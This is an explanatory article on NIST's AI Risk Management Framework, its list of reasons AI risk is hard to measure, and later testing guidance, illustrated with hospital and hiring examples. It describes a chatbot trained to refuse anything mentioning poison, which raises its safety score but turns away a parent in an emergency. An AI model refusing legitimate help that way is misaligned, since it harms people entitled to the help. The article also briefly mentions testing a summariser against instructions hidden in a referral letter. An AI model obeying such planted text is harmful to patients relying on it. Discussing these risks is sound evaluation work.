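# NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its call for a measurement science of AI

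## What the framework is and why NIST says AI risk is hard to measure

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce, published it in January 2023 as the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*. It describes how an organisation can identify an AI system's risks, measure them and act on the results. NIST also concedes that there is no consensus on reliable ways to measure those risks.

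This concession is striking because NIST specializes in measurement. Its laboratories calibrate instruments, supply reference materials with certified properties and maintain official time. A chemist who weighs a sample on a calibrated balance can report the result in a shared unit, with a margin of error, and a second chemist can check it. Nobody has an equivalent unit or procedure for the risk that a hiring tool will turn away good applicants or that a chatbot will give dangerous advice.

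Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST then worked on it for 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government, according to the online overview of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The agency held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts.

Because the framework is voluntary, an organisation may adopt some parts and leave others, and NIST says the actions in it are not a checklist. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. It also does not prescribe a risk tolerance, meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to reach its objectives. Two companies could therefore follow the framework faithfully, measure the same product and make opposite decisions about it.

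NIST divides AI risk management into four functions. Suppose an employer wants software to rank job applicants. Under Govern, the employer decides who answers for the tool and how much risk it will accept. Under Map, it works out which jobs the tool will serve, whom the rankings affect and what could go wrong, then makes an initial decision about whether to go ahead. Under Measure, which has 22 subcategories, it tests for those problems and tracks them. Under Manage, it commits money and staff to dealing with the risks it found, which it can reduce, transfer, avoid or accept. Govern applies throughout the other three. NIST expects most users to start with Map once their governance is in place, and to repeat the process as the system and its surroundings change.

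### Status in late 2026

NIST calls the framework a living document and planned a formal review no later than 2028. The White House prompted an earlier revision with its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, which directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to a notice above the web edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). Yet version 1.0 contains neither the word "misinformation" nor the phrase "climate change". It does mention diversity and inclusion, most prominently in a Govern category about the workforce, and one Measure subcategory covers environmental impact. NIST's list of measurement difficulties depends on none of these subjects, so the revision could leave it unchanged.

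In late August 2026 NIST still described the revised version as in progress, and no replacement had appeared by early December. The main page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* shows that the agency has meanwhile kept building on the 2023 text, with a concept note in April 2026 for a version tailored to critical infrastructure. NIST would number a minor revision 1.1 and a major one 2.0, and some websites already use these numbers. devfloor9's *NIST AI RMF*, an online guide for developers, gives the version as 1.1, and other sites report a published 2.0. I.S. Partners, a compliance firm, correctly says that NIST has released no such document.

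In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence" (SI), and NIST's newest titles use the new term. According to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*, the order does not change the legal definition for now.

### Risk, trustworthiness and TEVV

NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The simplest composite is probability times magnitude, which gives $1,000 for both a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million and a one-in-ten chance of losing $10,000. Many people would not treat those as the same risk, and NIST does not require them to, because it says only that risk is a function of the two quantities.

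Even under this loose definition, the usual AI test, a benchmark, is not enough to measure risk. Its score gives only the share of test items that a system got right or wrong. An evaluator also has to know how often such items come up in real use to estimate the probability of harm, and what happens to the people affected to estimate its magnitude.

The framework describes trustworthy AI as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for trustworthiness. Improving one characteristic can weaken another. When data is sparse, for example, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy. Measurement can reveal such a trade-off and show its size, but NIST makes clear that measurement cannot determine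 how to resolve it, because that depends on values.

Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. A ranking tool may be valid for warehouse jobs but not for nursing jobs. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A tool that ranks the same application third on Monday and fortieth on Tuesday is unreliable. Both terms also apply to measurements. A measurement is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliable if repeating it gives consistent results. A bathroom scale that always reads four kilograms too heavy is reliable but not valid.

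NIST uses the term TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) for the activities that produce evidence about a system. The framework defines only validation, so the other terms keep their ordinary engineering meanings. Testing is running the system under set conditions and recording what happens, evaluation is judging the results against criteria, and verification is checking that the builders met the specification. A system can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, if the specification requires a hiring tool to agree with past recruiters nine times out of ten, the tool can meet it by reproducing the recruiters' mistakes. NIST says that the people who verify and validate a system should ideally not be the people who test and evaluate it.

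TEVV starts before there is anything to run and continues after release.

| Stage | TEVV tasks, according to NIST | In the case of the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Design, planning and data | Validate the assumptions behind the design, the data collection and the measurements against the intended setting | Check whether past hiring decisions are a sound guide to who did the job well |
| Development | Validate and assess the model | Score the model on applications that played no part in its training |
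| Deployment | Validate the system in production; test and recalibrate its integration; examine user experience and compliance with legal, regulatory and ethical specifications | Try the tool inside the employer's own software, with the employer's own recruiters |
| Operation | Monitor, test and recalibrate; track incidents and errors; look for emergent properties; provide redress | Follow up complaints from rejected applicants and test again when the mix of jobs changes |

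The object of measurement changes from a model during development to a whole system from deployment onward, when people use it and its results affect others. Most of the measurement difficulties NIST describes come from this change.

### Seven difficulties

In section 1.2.1 of the framework, NIST lists reasons that AI risk is hard to measure. The web edition, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), numbers the same passage 1.1.1. Each entry is short and has no worked example.

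Most organisations buy at least part of the AI they use, so they rely on suppliers for some of the measurement. Suppose the vendor of the ranking tool reports that the tool agrees with experienced recruiters on 92% of applications. The employer wants to know how many qualified people it will turn away, and the vendor's figure may not show that even if it is accurate. NIST points out that the developer and the customer may use different metrics, that the developer may not disclose its methods, and that customers create new risks by how they build a component into their own products. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, also recognises the problem and makes third-party and vendor risk a separate component of its framework for bank examiners.

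Emergent risks are even harder to measure, because nobody can write a test for a harm that nobody has thought of. A shop might test its customer-service chatbot thoroughly on refunds and deliveries, and then learn, probably from a complaint, that customers have begun asking it which cleaning products they can safely mix. NIST's entry on emergent risks is the least detailed on its list. It says organisations should identify and track these risks, consider techniques for measuring them, and use impact assessments to think about harms in context. To do this, organisations would need good records of incidents, which supply the first evidence of how often unexpected harms occur. Such records are still at an early stage. In November 2026 NIST published a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants. Its announcement of the report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still listed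 monitoring, evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

In the passage's central entry, on reliable metrics, NIST writes that there is no consensus on robust and verifiable methods for measuring risk and trustworthiness, or on how such methods apply to different uses. It adds that a metric may reflect an organisation's reasons for developing it and not the underlying harm. People can also oversimplify a metric, game it, or rely on it for purposes it doesn't suit. Suppose a company scores its chatbot's safety by the share of dangerous requests it refuses. Developers can raise that score by training the chatbot to refuse anything that mentions poison, but it would then be more dangerous, because it would also refuse a question from a parent whose child has just swallowed some.

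An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply for jobs, 900 from one group and 100 from another, and the ranking tool wrongly rejects 2% of the first group and 20% of the second. That makes 18 and 20 people, or 38 in all, so the employer can truthfully report an error rate of 3.8% without revealing that the rate is ten times higher for the second group. NIST warns about this problem, and also that the people a system harms are not always its users. Rejected applicants never use the ranking tool, so a survey of the recruiters who do would miss them.

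A measurement taken early in an AI system's life may also give a different result from one taken later, and some risks lie dormant and grow as the system and its surroundings change. A bank that tests a fraud detector in January on last year's payments learns how well it catches last year's fraud, but by autumn the criminals may have changed their methods. The developer of a general model and a company that applies it to a particular use also see different risks, and NIST observes that the company may not realise that its use has created new ones. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, extending the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, in support of a security model that relies on continuous monitoring and updating. The proof concerns security rather than risk in general, but it fits NIST's 2023 point that results may differ depending on when a system is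 measured.

NIST says that controlled tests can yield important insights before deployment, but that the risks they measure may differ from those that emerge in operation. This is partly because people may use a system differently in a test than they do at work. In a trial, a recruiter who knows that researchers are watching may read every application and treat the model's ranking as a suggestion. In a busy week, the same recruiter may open only the top ten of 300 applications, so the same model's mistakes now determine who gets an interview. NIST notes elsewhere in the framework that people often perceive AI systems as more objective than humans. It also notes that under certain conditions, such as judgments based on perception, a person and an AI system together can produce more biased decisions than either alone, which a test of the model by itself cannot detect.

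NIST attributes inscrutability to three sources: the opacity of AI systems, poor documentation or disclosure, and uncertainty inherent in the systems. For example, a lender whose model turns down an applicant may be unable to tell whether the model used the postcode as a proxy for race. With conventional software, an auditor could look for the rule in the code. With a large trained model, the auditor mostly has to try inputs, watch the outputs, and guess how the model will behave on untested inputs. The three sources call for different remedies. A developer could write missing documentation right away, whereas opacity is a research problem. NIST also mentions in an appendix that standards for testing AI software are underdeveloped and that testers have trouble determining what to test.

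The last entry on the list is the human baseline. If a system replaces or assists people, its error rate means little until someone compares it with theirs. Suppose a hospital's triage software misses 4% of urgent cases. That is alarming if nurses miss 1% and an improvement if they miss 8%, but the hospital may well never have measured the nurses' rate. Even if the rates were equal, the software and the nurses could miss different patients and do different amounts of harm. Nurses may miss faint symptoms at the end of a long shift, for example, while the software may miss any patient who describes the pain in unusual words. NIST calls the baseline "difficult to systematize" because AI systems carry out different tasks from humans and perform them differently.

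NIST has started work on one version of this problem, measuring "uplift" from AI. Uplift usually means how much better people do at a task with AI's help than without it, so measuring it requires a comparison with people who work unaided. NIST announced a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and the draft is open for public comment until February 22, 2027.

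### What follows when a risk cannot be measured

Before listing the difficulties, NIST warns that an organisation's inability to measure a risk properly does not imply that the system poses either a high or a low risk.

The warning means that a lack of figures for harm reflects the limits of the measuring instruments and doesn't show how risky a system is. It is not evidence for a company that its product is safe, or for a critic that the product is dangerous. If an employer has no way to count the good applicants its tool turned away, it has no basis for assuming that the number is zero or that it is large.

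This reasoning is hard to fault, but it gives little guidance to someone who has to decide soon, because NIST supplies no default for unknown risks. Under a voluntary framework, a company in a hurry can easily treat an unknown risk as a low one. The definition of risk offers some help, although NIST does not spell this out. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and a company may know one without knowing the other. Nobody may know how often a song recommender or an insulin-dosing program will fail in use, but anyone can see that a failure of the insulin program could kill a patient.

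NIST says that when a system presents unacceptable risk, for example because severe harms are already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk. But someone first has to establish that a catastrophic risk is present, either by measuring it or by making a judgment without a measurement.

### Where the call for better measurement lies

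NIST calls for a measurement science of AI, as people often say, but the parts of that call are spread across three places.

In Section 1.2.1, NIST describes the lack of consensus on measurement methods as a challenge but does not assign anyone to resolve it. In Section 5.3, which introduces the Measure function, NIST briefly tells the framework's users that new types of measurement, both qualitative and quantitative, may need to be developed. This remark is hedged, and it is easy to miss in the middle of a paragraph about documentation and transparency.

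In the Roadmap, a companion document on future work, NIST says it will work with the broader community to develop tools, benchmarks, testbeds and standardised methodologies for evaluating risks and trustworthiness. This commitment appears under the heading "Expanded TEVV efforts". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a testbed is a controlled environment for running systems. Standardised methods matter most for addressing the lack of consensus on measurement methods, because two laboratories that follow the same procedure can compare their results. NIST wants the work to include a "socio-technical lens", which means considering the people and institutions around a system as well as its code.

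This is still a modest promise with no dates, and NIST says its involvement in Roadmap activities will depend partly on its resources. Other organisations may carry them out independently. NIST repeated its concerns about the state of measurement in the 2024 Generative AI Profile, so it evidently did not think the first eighteen months had solved the problem.

In July 2026, NIST introduced some of the promised infrastructure, its AI Technology Evaluation, which will provide exclusive data for grading models' performance in select areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Using test data that developers have never seen would prevent one way of gaming a metric, which is training a model on the test questions. It would help much less with the recruiter who opens only the top ten applications, or the nurses whose error rate nobody has recorded.

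## Choosing what to measure and recording what cannot be measured

An organisation that follows the framework has to use the measurement methods that exist and keep track of the risks they miss. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) describes this work in the 22 subcategories of the Measure function. Three cover choosing metrics (1.1 to 1.3), thirteen cover evaluating the system (2.1 to 2.13), three cover tracking risks over time (3.1 to 3.3), and three cover checking the measurements against the setting where people use the system (4.1 to 4.3). This order works well as a procedure, though NIST does not require it. NIST's online companion to the framework, the Playbook, gives optional suggestions for every subcategory in the framework, and those for this function are in *Measure*.

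Suppose a hospital buys a tool that condenses a patient's record, often hundreds of pages long, into one page for the admitting doctor. The hospital expects to produce 20,000 summaries a year. Using the framework's Map function, it has identified five risks. A summary may leave out a critical fact, such as an allergy. It may state something that is not in the record. It may be worse for patients who speak through an interpreter. It may get every fact right but still mislead by stressing the less important ones. Finally, doctors may lose the habit of checking the full record.

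### Choosing metrics, limits and assessors

Under subcategory 1.1, organisations should start with the most significant risks. They estimate significance under Map 5.1, which covers the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. Suggested evidence includes past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. This is slightly circular, because an organisation needs a rough measurement of each risk to decide which ones to measure, and a risk that nobody has studied can easily end up at the bottom of the list. The hospital can guard against this by ranking a risk on severity alone when it cannot estimate the likelihood. Misleading emphasis stays near the top because it could cause a wrong diagnosis.

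To measure omissions, the hospital asks two reviewers to compare each test summary with the full record and look for missing facts from an agreed list. It also considers a cheaper, automatic score that counts how many words a summary shares with one written by a doctor, but rejects it because "allergic to penicillin" and "not allergic to penicillin" differ by only one word. The Playbook suggests recording rejected metrics and the criteria for choosing between them. An auditor can then check whether the hospital dropped a metric because it was uninformative or because the result was embarrassing.

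The Playbook also suggests defining acceptable limits in advance, along with what to do if the system exceeds them. These limits are easier to judge as numbers of patients than as percentages. If 1% of summaries omit a critical fact, that is 200 summaries a year. If doctors notice 90% of those omissions, they will treat 20 patients a year without knowing something important. To decide whether it can accept that number, the hospital first needs a human baseline, which is how often doctors miss such facts when they read the record themselves. NIST lists this comparison under 3.1, among the tracking activities.

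Metrics also become outdated, so subcategory 1.2 calls for reassessing them regularly. The Playbook recommends checking whether measurements taken in one context hold in another, and developing new metrics when the old ones don't help anyone fix the system. For example, if the vendor tested the tool at a hospital with typed records, its figures may not apply to a hospital with decades of scanned letters.

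Subcategory 1.3 calls for assessors who were not front-line developers of the system. At a hospital that bought its tool, even the executive who signed the contract would meet this requirement, despite having a stake in good results. The Playbook goes further and suggests checking whether the testing process gives people an incentive to find problems, and whether the testers have enough independence, standing and resources. The hospital therefore picks reviewers who had no part in the purchase.

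### Evaluating the tool and finding pockets of failure

Measure 2 covers the conduct of the tests, the characteristics of trustworthy AI and the quality of the metrics themselves.

| Subcategories | What NIST asks for | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 to 2.4 | Document the test sets, metrics and tools; protect human participants and represent the relevant population; test in conditions like those of deployment; monitor the system in production | Test on the hospital's own records, with its own doctors, during a busy shift |
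| 2.5 and 2.6 | Demonstrate that the system is valid, reliable and safe, and that it can fail safely | Summarise the same record several times; check that the tool gives a warning when pages are unreadable |
| 2.7 and 2.10 | Evaluate security and resilience; examine privacy risk | Try to manipulate a summary through text hidden in a referral letter; look for details of other patients |
| 2.8 and 2.9 | Examine transparency and accountability; explain the model and interpret its output in context | Count how often doctors correct a summary; link each sentence to its source in the record |
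| 2.11 and 2.12 | Evaluate fairness and bias; assess environmental impact | Compare omissions for patients with and without an interpreter; estimate electricity use |
| 2.13 | Evaluate whether the metrics and testing processes work | Check whether the omission rate predicts the mistakes doctors report later |

NIST asks the organisation to demonstrate that a system is valid, reliable and safe, and that the remaining safety risk does not exceed the organisation's tolerance. It asks only that security, privacy and fairness be evaluated or examined, and the results documented. A hospital that found and documented a large gap between patient groups would meet the wording of 2.11, the fairness item, even if it did nothing to reduce the gap. The Playbook goes further by suggesting that organisations decide in advance what to do when disparities rise above acceptable levels, according to *Framing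 the Risk Management Framework* (2023), a commentary by Winters and Fergusson for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group.

Suppose the reviewers check 500 summaries and find that 10 of them, or 2%, omit a critical fact. In the Playbook's discussion of 1.3, NIST recommends looking beyond averages across test cases to "pockets of failures" that could have serious consequences. The hospital sorts its results by type of record and finds that six of the ten omissions occurred among the 40 records with scanned pages, a rate of 15%. Among the other 460 records, the rate was 0.9%. Sorting by age, sex or ethnicity might not have revealed this, so it helps to ask people who know the records which ones are likely to cause errors.

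### Recording the risks that have no metric

Under the second sentence of subcategory 1.1, organisations should properly document the risks or characteristics that they will not, or cannot, measure. This guidance matters more for AI than it would for most technologies. NIST added the words "or cannot" late. In comments on the second draft, the American Civil Liberties Union quoted a version that covered only what an organisation "will not" measure, though it objected to the sentence for other reasons (ACLU, 2022).

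The Playbook asks for a justification for non-measurement but does not specify what a good one contains. At a minimum, the hospital should record whether no method exists or it has decided not to pay for one that does, and what would have to change before measurement could begin. The distinction matters because the hospital can reverse its own decision, but only research can supply a missing method.

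The hospital draws up a table of its five risks before launching the tool in March 2027.

| Risk | Metric | Limit | Person responsible | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission of a critical fact | Share of summaries that lack a fact on the agreed list | 1% overall; 2% for any type of record | Chief pharmacist | June 1, 2027 |
| Statement with no support in the record | Share of summaries with an unsupported statement that could change treatment | 0.5% | Head of clinical records | June 1, 2027 |
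| Worse summaries for patients with an interpreter | Difference in omission rates | 1 percentage point | Head of patient safety | June 1, 2027 |
| Misleading emphasis | None usable | None; early-review trigger instead | Medical director | April 1, 2027 |
| Doctors stop checking the full record | None usable before launch | None; early-review trigger instead | Director of emergency medicine | April 1, 2027 |

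The unmeasured risks have earlier review dates because the hospital knows less about them. They also need a fuller entry.

| | Misleading emphasis | Doctors stop checking the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Cannot measure: three senior doctors disagreed about the most important fact in 22 of 50 test records, so reviewers have no standard to mark against | Will not measure yet: the habit would take months to change, and the hospital has not funded a controlled comparison |
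| Substitute signals | Doctors' reports of misleading summaries; a monthly discussion of ten summaries | How often doctors open the full record; how many notice a planted error in a training exercise |
| Trigger for early review | One delayed treatment, or two similar reports in a month | A fall of one third from the first month's level, or one incident in which the full record contained the missed fact |

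Substitute signals are weaker than metrics, and the hospital should not treat them as equivalent. If doctors open the full record less often, they may have become careless, or they may have learned correctly that the summaries are good enough for simple cases. The hospital can use this signal to decide when to investigate, but not to determine how many patients the change has harmed.

Subcategory 3.2 calls on organisations to consider ways of tracking risks where current measurement techniques work poorly or metrics are not yet available. The Playbook suggests recourse mechanisms (ways for people to get a faulty output corrected), bug bounties (rewards for finding faults), research into how people use the system, and discussions with those it affects. Bug bounties are most familiar from computer security, but the Playbook's references include one that Twitter ran in 2021 for algorithmic bias.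 A hospital could hardly open patient records to the public for a bug bounty, but it could run one on invented records.

The Playbook also tells organisations to identify who is responsible for tracking these risks. One of its documentation questions is whether the person who receives a concern has the authority to modify, limit or stop the use of the system, which is a good test of the "person responsible" column. If the director of emergency medicine needs approval from a committee that meets quarterly to switch off the tool, the committee is the responsible party.

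Under 3.2, NIST suggests that organisations determine and document the rate and severity of difficult-to-measure risks when they allocate resources or decide whether to go ahead with the next version of a system. This looks contradictory, because if the hospital could determine the rate, the risk would not be difficult to measure. The most sensible reading is that the hospital should write down a rough figure and its source. Suppose doctors report several misleading summaries among the first 5,000, and the medical director confirms six. The hospital can then record "at least six in 5,000" rather than "six in 5,000", because a doctor who has been misled by a summary is unlikely to report it.

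### From results to a decision

Organizations use measurement results in the Manage function, where subcategory 1.1 has them decide whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook's chapter on this function, says that formally weighing a system's negative risks against its benefits is standard practice and that AI may not be the right solution. For example, the hospital could consider a plain printout of the allergies and drugs already in its database.

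The tool's omission rate is 2%, above the 1% limit. When trustworthy characteristics conflict, NIST's options include recalibrating a system, mitigating its impact and removing it, and the hospital has the same options here. It decides to exclude records with scanned pages and have doctors read those records in full. The omission rate for the remaining records is 0.9%, just within the limit. But the hospital chose this restriction after seeing the results, and with only four omissions, luck could have affected the rate, so it should test the restricted tool on new records before launch.

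Under Measure 2.6, the remaining safety risk should not exceed the organisation's tolerance, and Manage 1.4 defines residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks. Because two of the hospital's risks are unmeasured, it cannot calculate this sum or show that it is within its tolerance. It can ask an executive to accept the two risks by name and in writing, which fits the Govern subcategory on executive responsibility (2.3). It can also limit the possible harm by starting with two wards.

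After launch, the hospital repeats its measurements and compares them with the earlier ones, as the Playbook suggests. Suppose a sample of 500 summaries now contains 12 omissions, or 2.4%, because a nearby clinic has begun sending letters as photographs. The hospital's software does not recognise these as scans, so the exclusion no longer works. ACLU commenters had warned about this type of failure. They pointed out that the draft called for testing in conditions similar to deployment but not for measuring whether those conditions later changed, and gave the example of models trained before the COVID-19 pandemic. The Playbook fills part of this gap. The suggestions that Winters and Fergusson list under 2.4 include alerts for when new input data differs from the data in pre-deployment tests.

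Complaints are also evidence, but a low number can mean that people don't know how to complain. The Playbook therefore suggests, under 3.3, measuring awareness of the feedback process as well as participation in it. For 4.1, it recommends interviewing users in settings where they can share their doubts openly. Interviews can also reveal unplanned uses. The ACLU described a 2022 case in which the US Food and Drug Administration found clinicians using software for diagnostic information about strokes, although it was intended only to help prioritise cases. Testing how well the software prioritised cases would not have detected this problem.

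Subcategory 4.2 calls for domain experts to help judge whether the system still performs as intended, and 4.3 calls for evidence of improvement or decline, including field data. Whenever the vendor updates the model, the hospital can rerun the original test set to see what changed. Manage 2.4 calls for a working mechanism to disengage or deactivate the system if the results are bad enough, with someone assigned to use it.

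### Complying without measuring

A less careful hospital could write "no accepted metric exists" beside all five risks and launch the tool the next day. It could fairly claim to have followed the second sentence of 1.1, because NIST does not define proper documentation or say who should judge the justification. Winters and Fergusson sort the Playbook's actions under four recommendations and place justified non-measurement under "identify and document", next to routine tasks such as recording the criteria for choosing metrics. Their classification is faithful to the text, and it shows how easily an organization can treat a serious gap in measurement as routine paperwork.

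The careless hospital would still fail subcategories 2.5 and 2.6, because it could not demonstrate that its tool was valid, reliable or safe, but it is free to leave both out. Rewriting 1.1 would not close this loophole, which comes from the freedom to choose subcategories.

The ACLU proposed giving users and affected communities a say in which risks an organisation measures, because it considered consultation alone "simply insufficient". The final version of 1.3 still provides for consultation, and only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an organisation that tolerates more risk can consult fewer people. The ACLU also proposed that if accounting for a system's risks and costs is infeasible, the organisation should by default treat the system as unfit for production, withdraw it and perhaps use something simpler.

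Applied literally to every risk, that default would ban the hospital's tool, along with summaries written by junior doctors, since nobody can measure their emphasis either. The default works better as a comparison. If the printout of allergies and drugs meets most of the need and the hospital can check it fully, the AI tool needs a clear advantage to justify its two unknowns. The ACLU also wanted organisations to publish in advance the conditions that would make them abandon a system, and to treat abandonment as routine. It cited Amazon, which scrapped a hiring program that was inefficient and biased against women. The hospital's triggers resemble such a list, but they are private and lead to a review rather than a shutdown.

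### Who sets the tolerance and who enforces it

A hospital that tolerates 1% omissions and one that tolerates 5% can both meet 2.6 with the same tool. The patients who bear the risk do not choose the number, a point the ACLU made about society in general. NIST replies, in effect, that acceptable risk depends heavily on context, and that organisations should follow their sector's rules where these exist and otherwise define a "reasonable" tolerance. Some supervisors supply more structure. The OCC framework for bank examiners, for example, includes an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. NIST admits that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where the difficulties of specifying tolerances remain unresolved.

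NIST's strongest answer to these objections is its instruction to stop development and deployment when risk is unacceptable. The ACLU quoted an earlier wording, which said organisations should stop in some cases of the "highest" risk until they could sufficiently mitigate it, and complained that nobody had explained how to identify the highest risk. The final text replaces "highest" with "unacceptable" and "mitigated" with "managed". NIST's examples of unacceptable risk constrain an honest reader, but the organisation still decides what is unacceptable in other cases. "Managed" may also be weaker than "mitigated", since NIST lists accepting a risk among the responses under Manage.

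Nothing in the framework compels anyone to stop. The ACLU thought it unrealistic to expect companies to use a voluntary framework to decide whether to seek profit from a tool they had already invested in, unless a regulator or a binding agreement with a third party held them to it. NIST partly concedes this, saying that use of the framework alone will not provide the appropriate incentives. It defends flexibility on the grounds that organisations of all sizes and in all sectors should be able to use the framework, to varying degrees, as the technology changes. This argument has some merit, because as long as experts disagree about which metrics work, a rule that imposed particular metrics could force organisations to optimise for bad ones.

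That argument supports freedom in choosing metrics, but it is a much weaker justification for keeping the results private or leaving out unmeasured risks. A customer, such as the hospital buying the tool, can demand this information by contract. NIST is also working on templates for public-facing AI documentation and sought comments on a first version until September 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026). A required entry for unmeasured risks would let outsiders judge the justifications for not measuring them.

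### Promised guidance on tolerance and effectiveness

In the Roadmap, NIST promised to work with others on methods for developing reasonable risk tolerances and on ways to evaluate the framework's effectiveness. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) also listed evaluations, including ways to measure "bottom-line improvements" in trustworthiness, as future activities. In mid-2026 the Roadmap still described both projects in the future tense, and NIST's list of products on the framework's main page included neither an effectiveness study nor guidance on risk tolerance.

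The closest recent document is *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a general NIST draft open for comment until December 7. It explains how organisations can use registers of technology risks to inform decisions about the whole enterprise, and NIST counts AI among the technologies it covers. The draft could help the hospital's board compare the summary tool's risks with those of, say, a cyberattack, but it does not provide a method for deciding how many omitted allergies to accept.

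NIST encourages users to evaluate whether the framework has improved their risk management. The hospital could start by listing every incident that involved the tool in its first year and counting how many match one of the five risks in its table. If most do not match, the hospital's main failure was under Map, and better metrics for those five risks would not have prevented it.

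## Designing a test and stating how far its result can be trusted

The hospital's restricted tool met its 1% limit with four omissions in 460 summaries, but a tool with a true omission rate of 1.5% would produce four or fewer in almost one in five samples of that size. The AI RMF calls for "associated measures of uncertainty" but includes no method for calculating them.

NIST published three documents on testing methods in 2026, all of them optional to follow. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates leading AI models, published draft guidance on automated benchmarks in January (NIST AI 800-2). A report on the statistics of benchmarks followed in February (NIST AI 800-3), and a draft method for designing tests around an organisation's own goals came out in August (NIST AI 200-2). NIST has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for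 Super Intelligence.

### From an objective to a test

In an automated benchmark evaluation, software marks the model's answers. CAISI divides the work into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the 800-2 draft.

A test's objective comes first because it determines which result matters. A hospital choosing between two vendors can compare their average omission rates on the same records. If it wants to know whether a tool could kill someone, it should look at the worst summaries, because the average is nearly useless for that purpose. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft as saying that high-stakes assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior".

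The evaluator then defines the quality to measure, which specialists call the construct. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, builds on the 800-2 draft. The guide calls for a working definition, a statement of what the definition leaves out, and separate measurement of any components. For example, "summary quality" is too vague because a summary can include every important fact and also an invented diagnosis. The evaluator could instead measure the share of summaries that omit at least one fact on an agreed list, which is specific enough to test.

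The Network advises evaluators choosing an existing benchmark to read its test items where possible and to check that the difficulty suits their purpose. If every leading model scores 97%, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. Evaluators should also calculate how many items they need to detect a difference that matters to them, which is known as a power analysis. NIST runs an online Metrology Center that matches metrics and tools to the framework's trustworthiness characteristics, but it does not endorse the metrics or tools.

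Often no existing benchmark fits. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced the 200-2 draft, which is meant for building custom assessments. An organisation tests its system through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. A hospital might compare summaries with full records in one Event, watch its doctors use the system on a simulated shift in another, and use both as evidence about what the summaries omit.

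*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) reports that the draft has four stages: articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate. The organisation states its objectives, designs the measurements, carries them out, and works out what the results mean for its decision. Marks, a risk consultant, welcomes the absence of a standard list of tests, because companies can complete a checklist without learning whether they assessed the right risk. But the lack of standard tests also makes results harder to compare. Two hospitals that each design their own assessment may learn a lot about their tools and still be unable to tell which tool is safer.

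### Running the test

Giving every model the same prompt may not make a comparison fair, because the wording may suit one model and confuse another. The Network recommends always keeping the scoring the same, but letting the prompts differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best.

Evaluators must adjust prompts on data they don't use for the final result. Otherwise the prompts may suit those particular questions and the score will be too high. As a starting point, the Network suggests two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. This split could make the result of a small evaluation imprecise. A clinic with 400 records might have only 100 left for the final test, and three errors in 100 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 1.0% to 8.5%. A footnote in the guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb and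 says that the absolute size of the sets matters more. A clinic that barely adjusts its prompts should keep most of its records for the final test.

If a language model marks the answers, people should also mark a representative sample and compare the results. The evaluator should record the model version, the settings, and every input and output. They should also record which company serves the model, because the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on who serves it. A small trial run can catch mistakes before the organisation pays for the full one.

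Repetition is more contentious. Princeton University researchers say the 800-2 draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and they want repeated trials to be a basic requirement. In a study with more than 500 benchmark runs, they gave 14 leading models every task five times. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability, which combined consistency, robustness and the ability to predict failure, improved only marginally. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks. They still make a good practical point about consistency. If a tool always fails on scanned records, the hospital can keep those records away from it, but it can't do that when the tool fails on different records each time.

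### Fixed questions and the population they stand for

Suppose a model answers 83 of 100 benchmark questions correctly. NIST's *New Report*, which announced 800-3, distinguishes two things this score might estimate, which are benchmark accuracy, or how well the model does on these 100 questions, and generalized accuracy, or how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The best estimate of both may be 83%, but the uncertainty differs.

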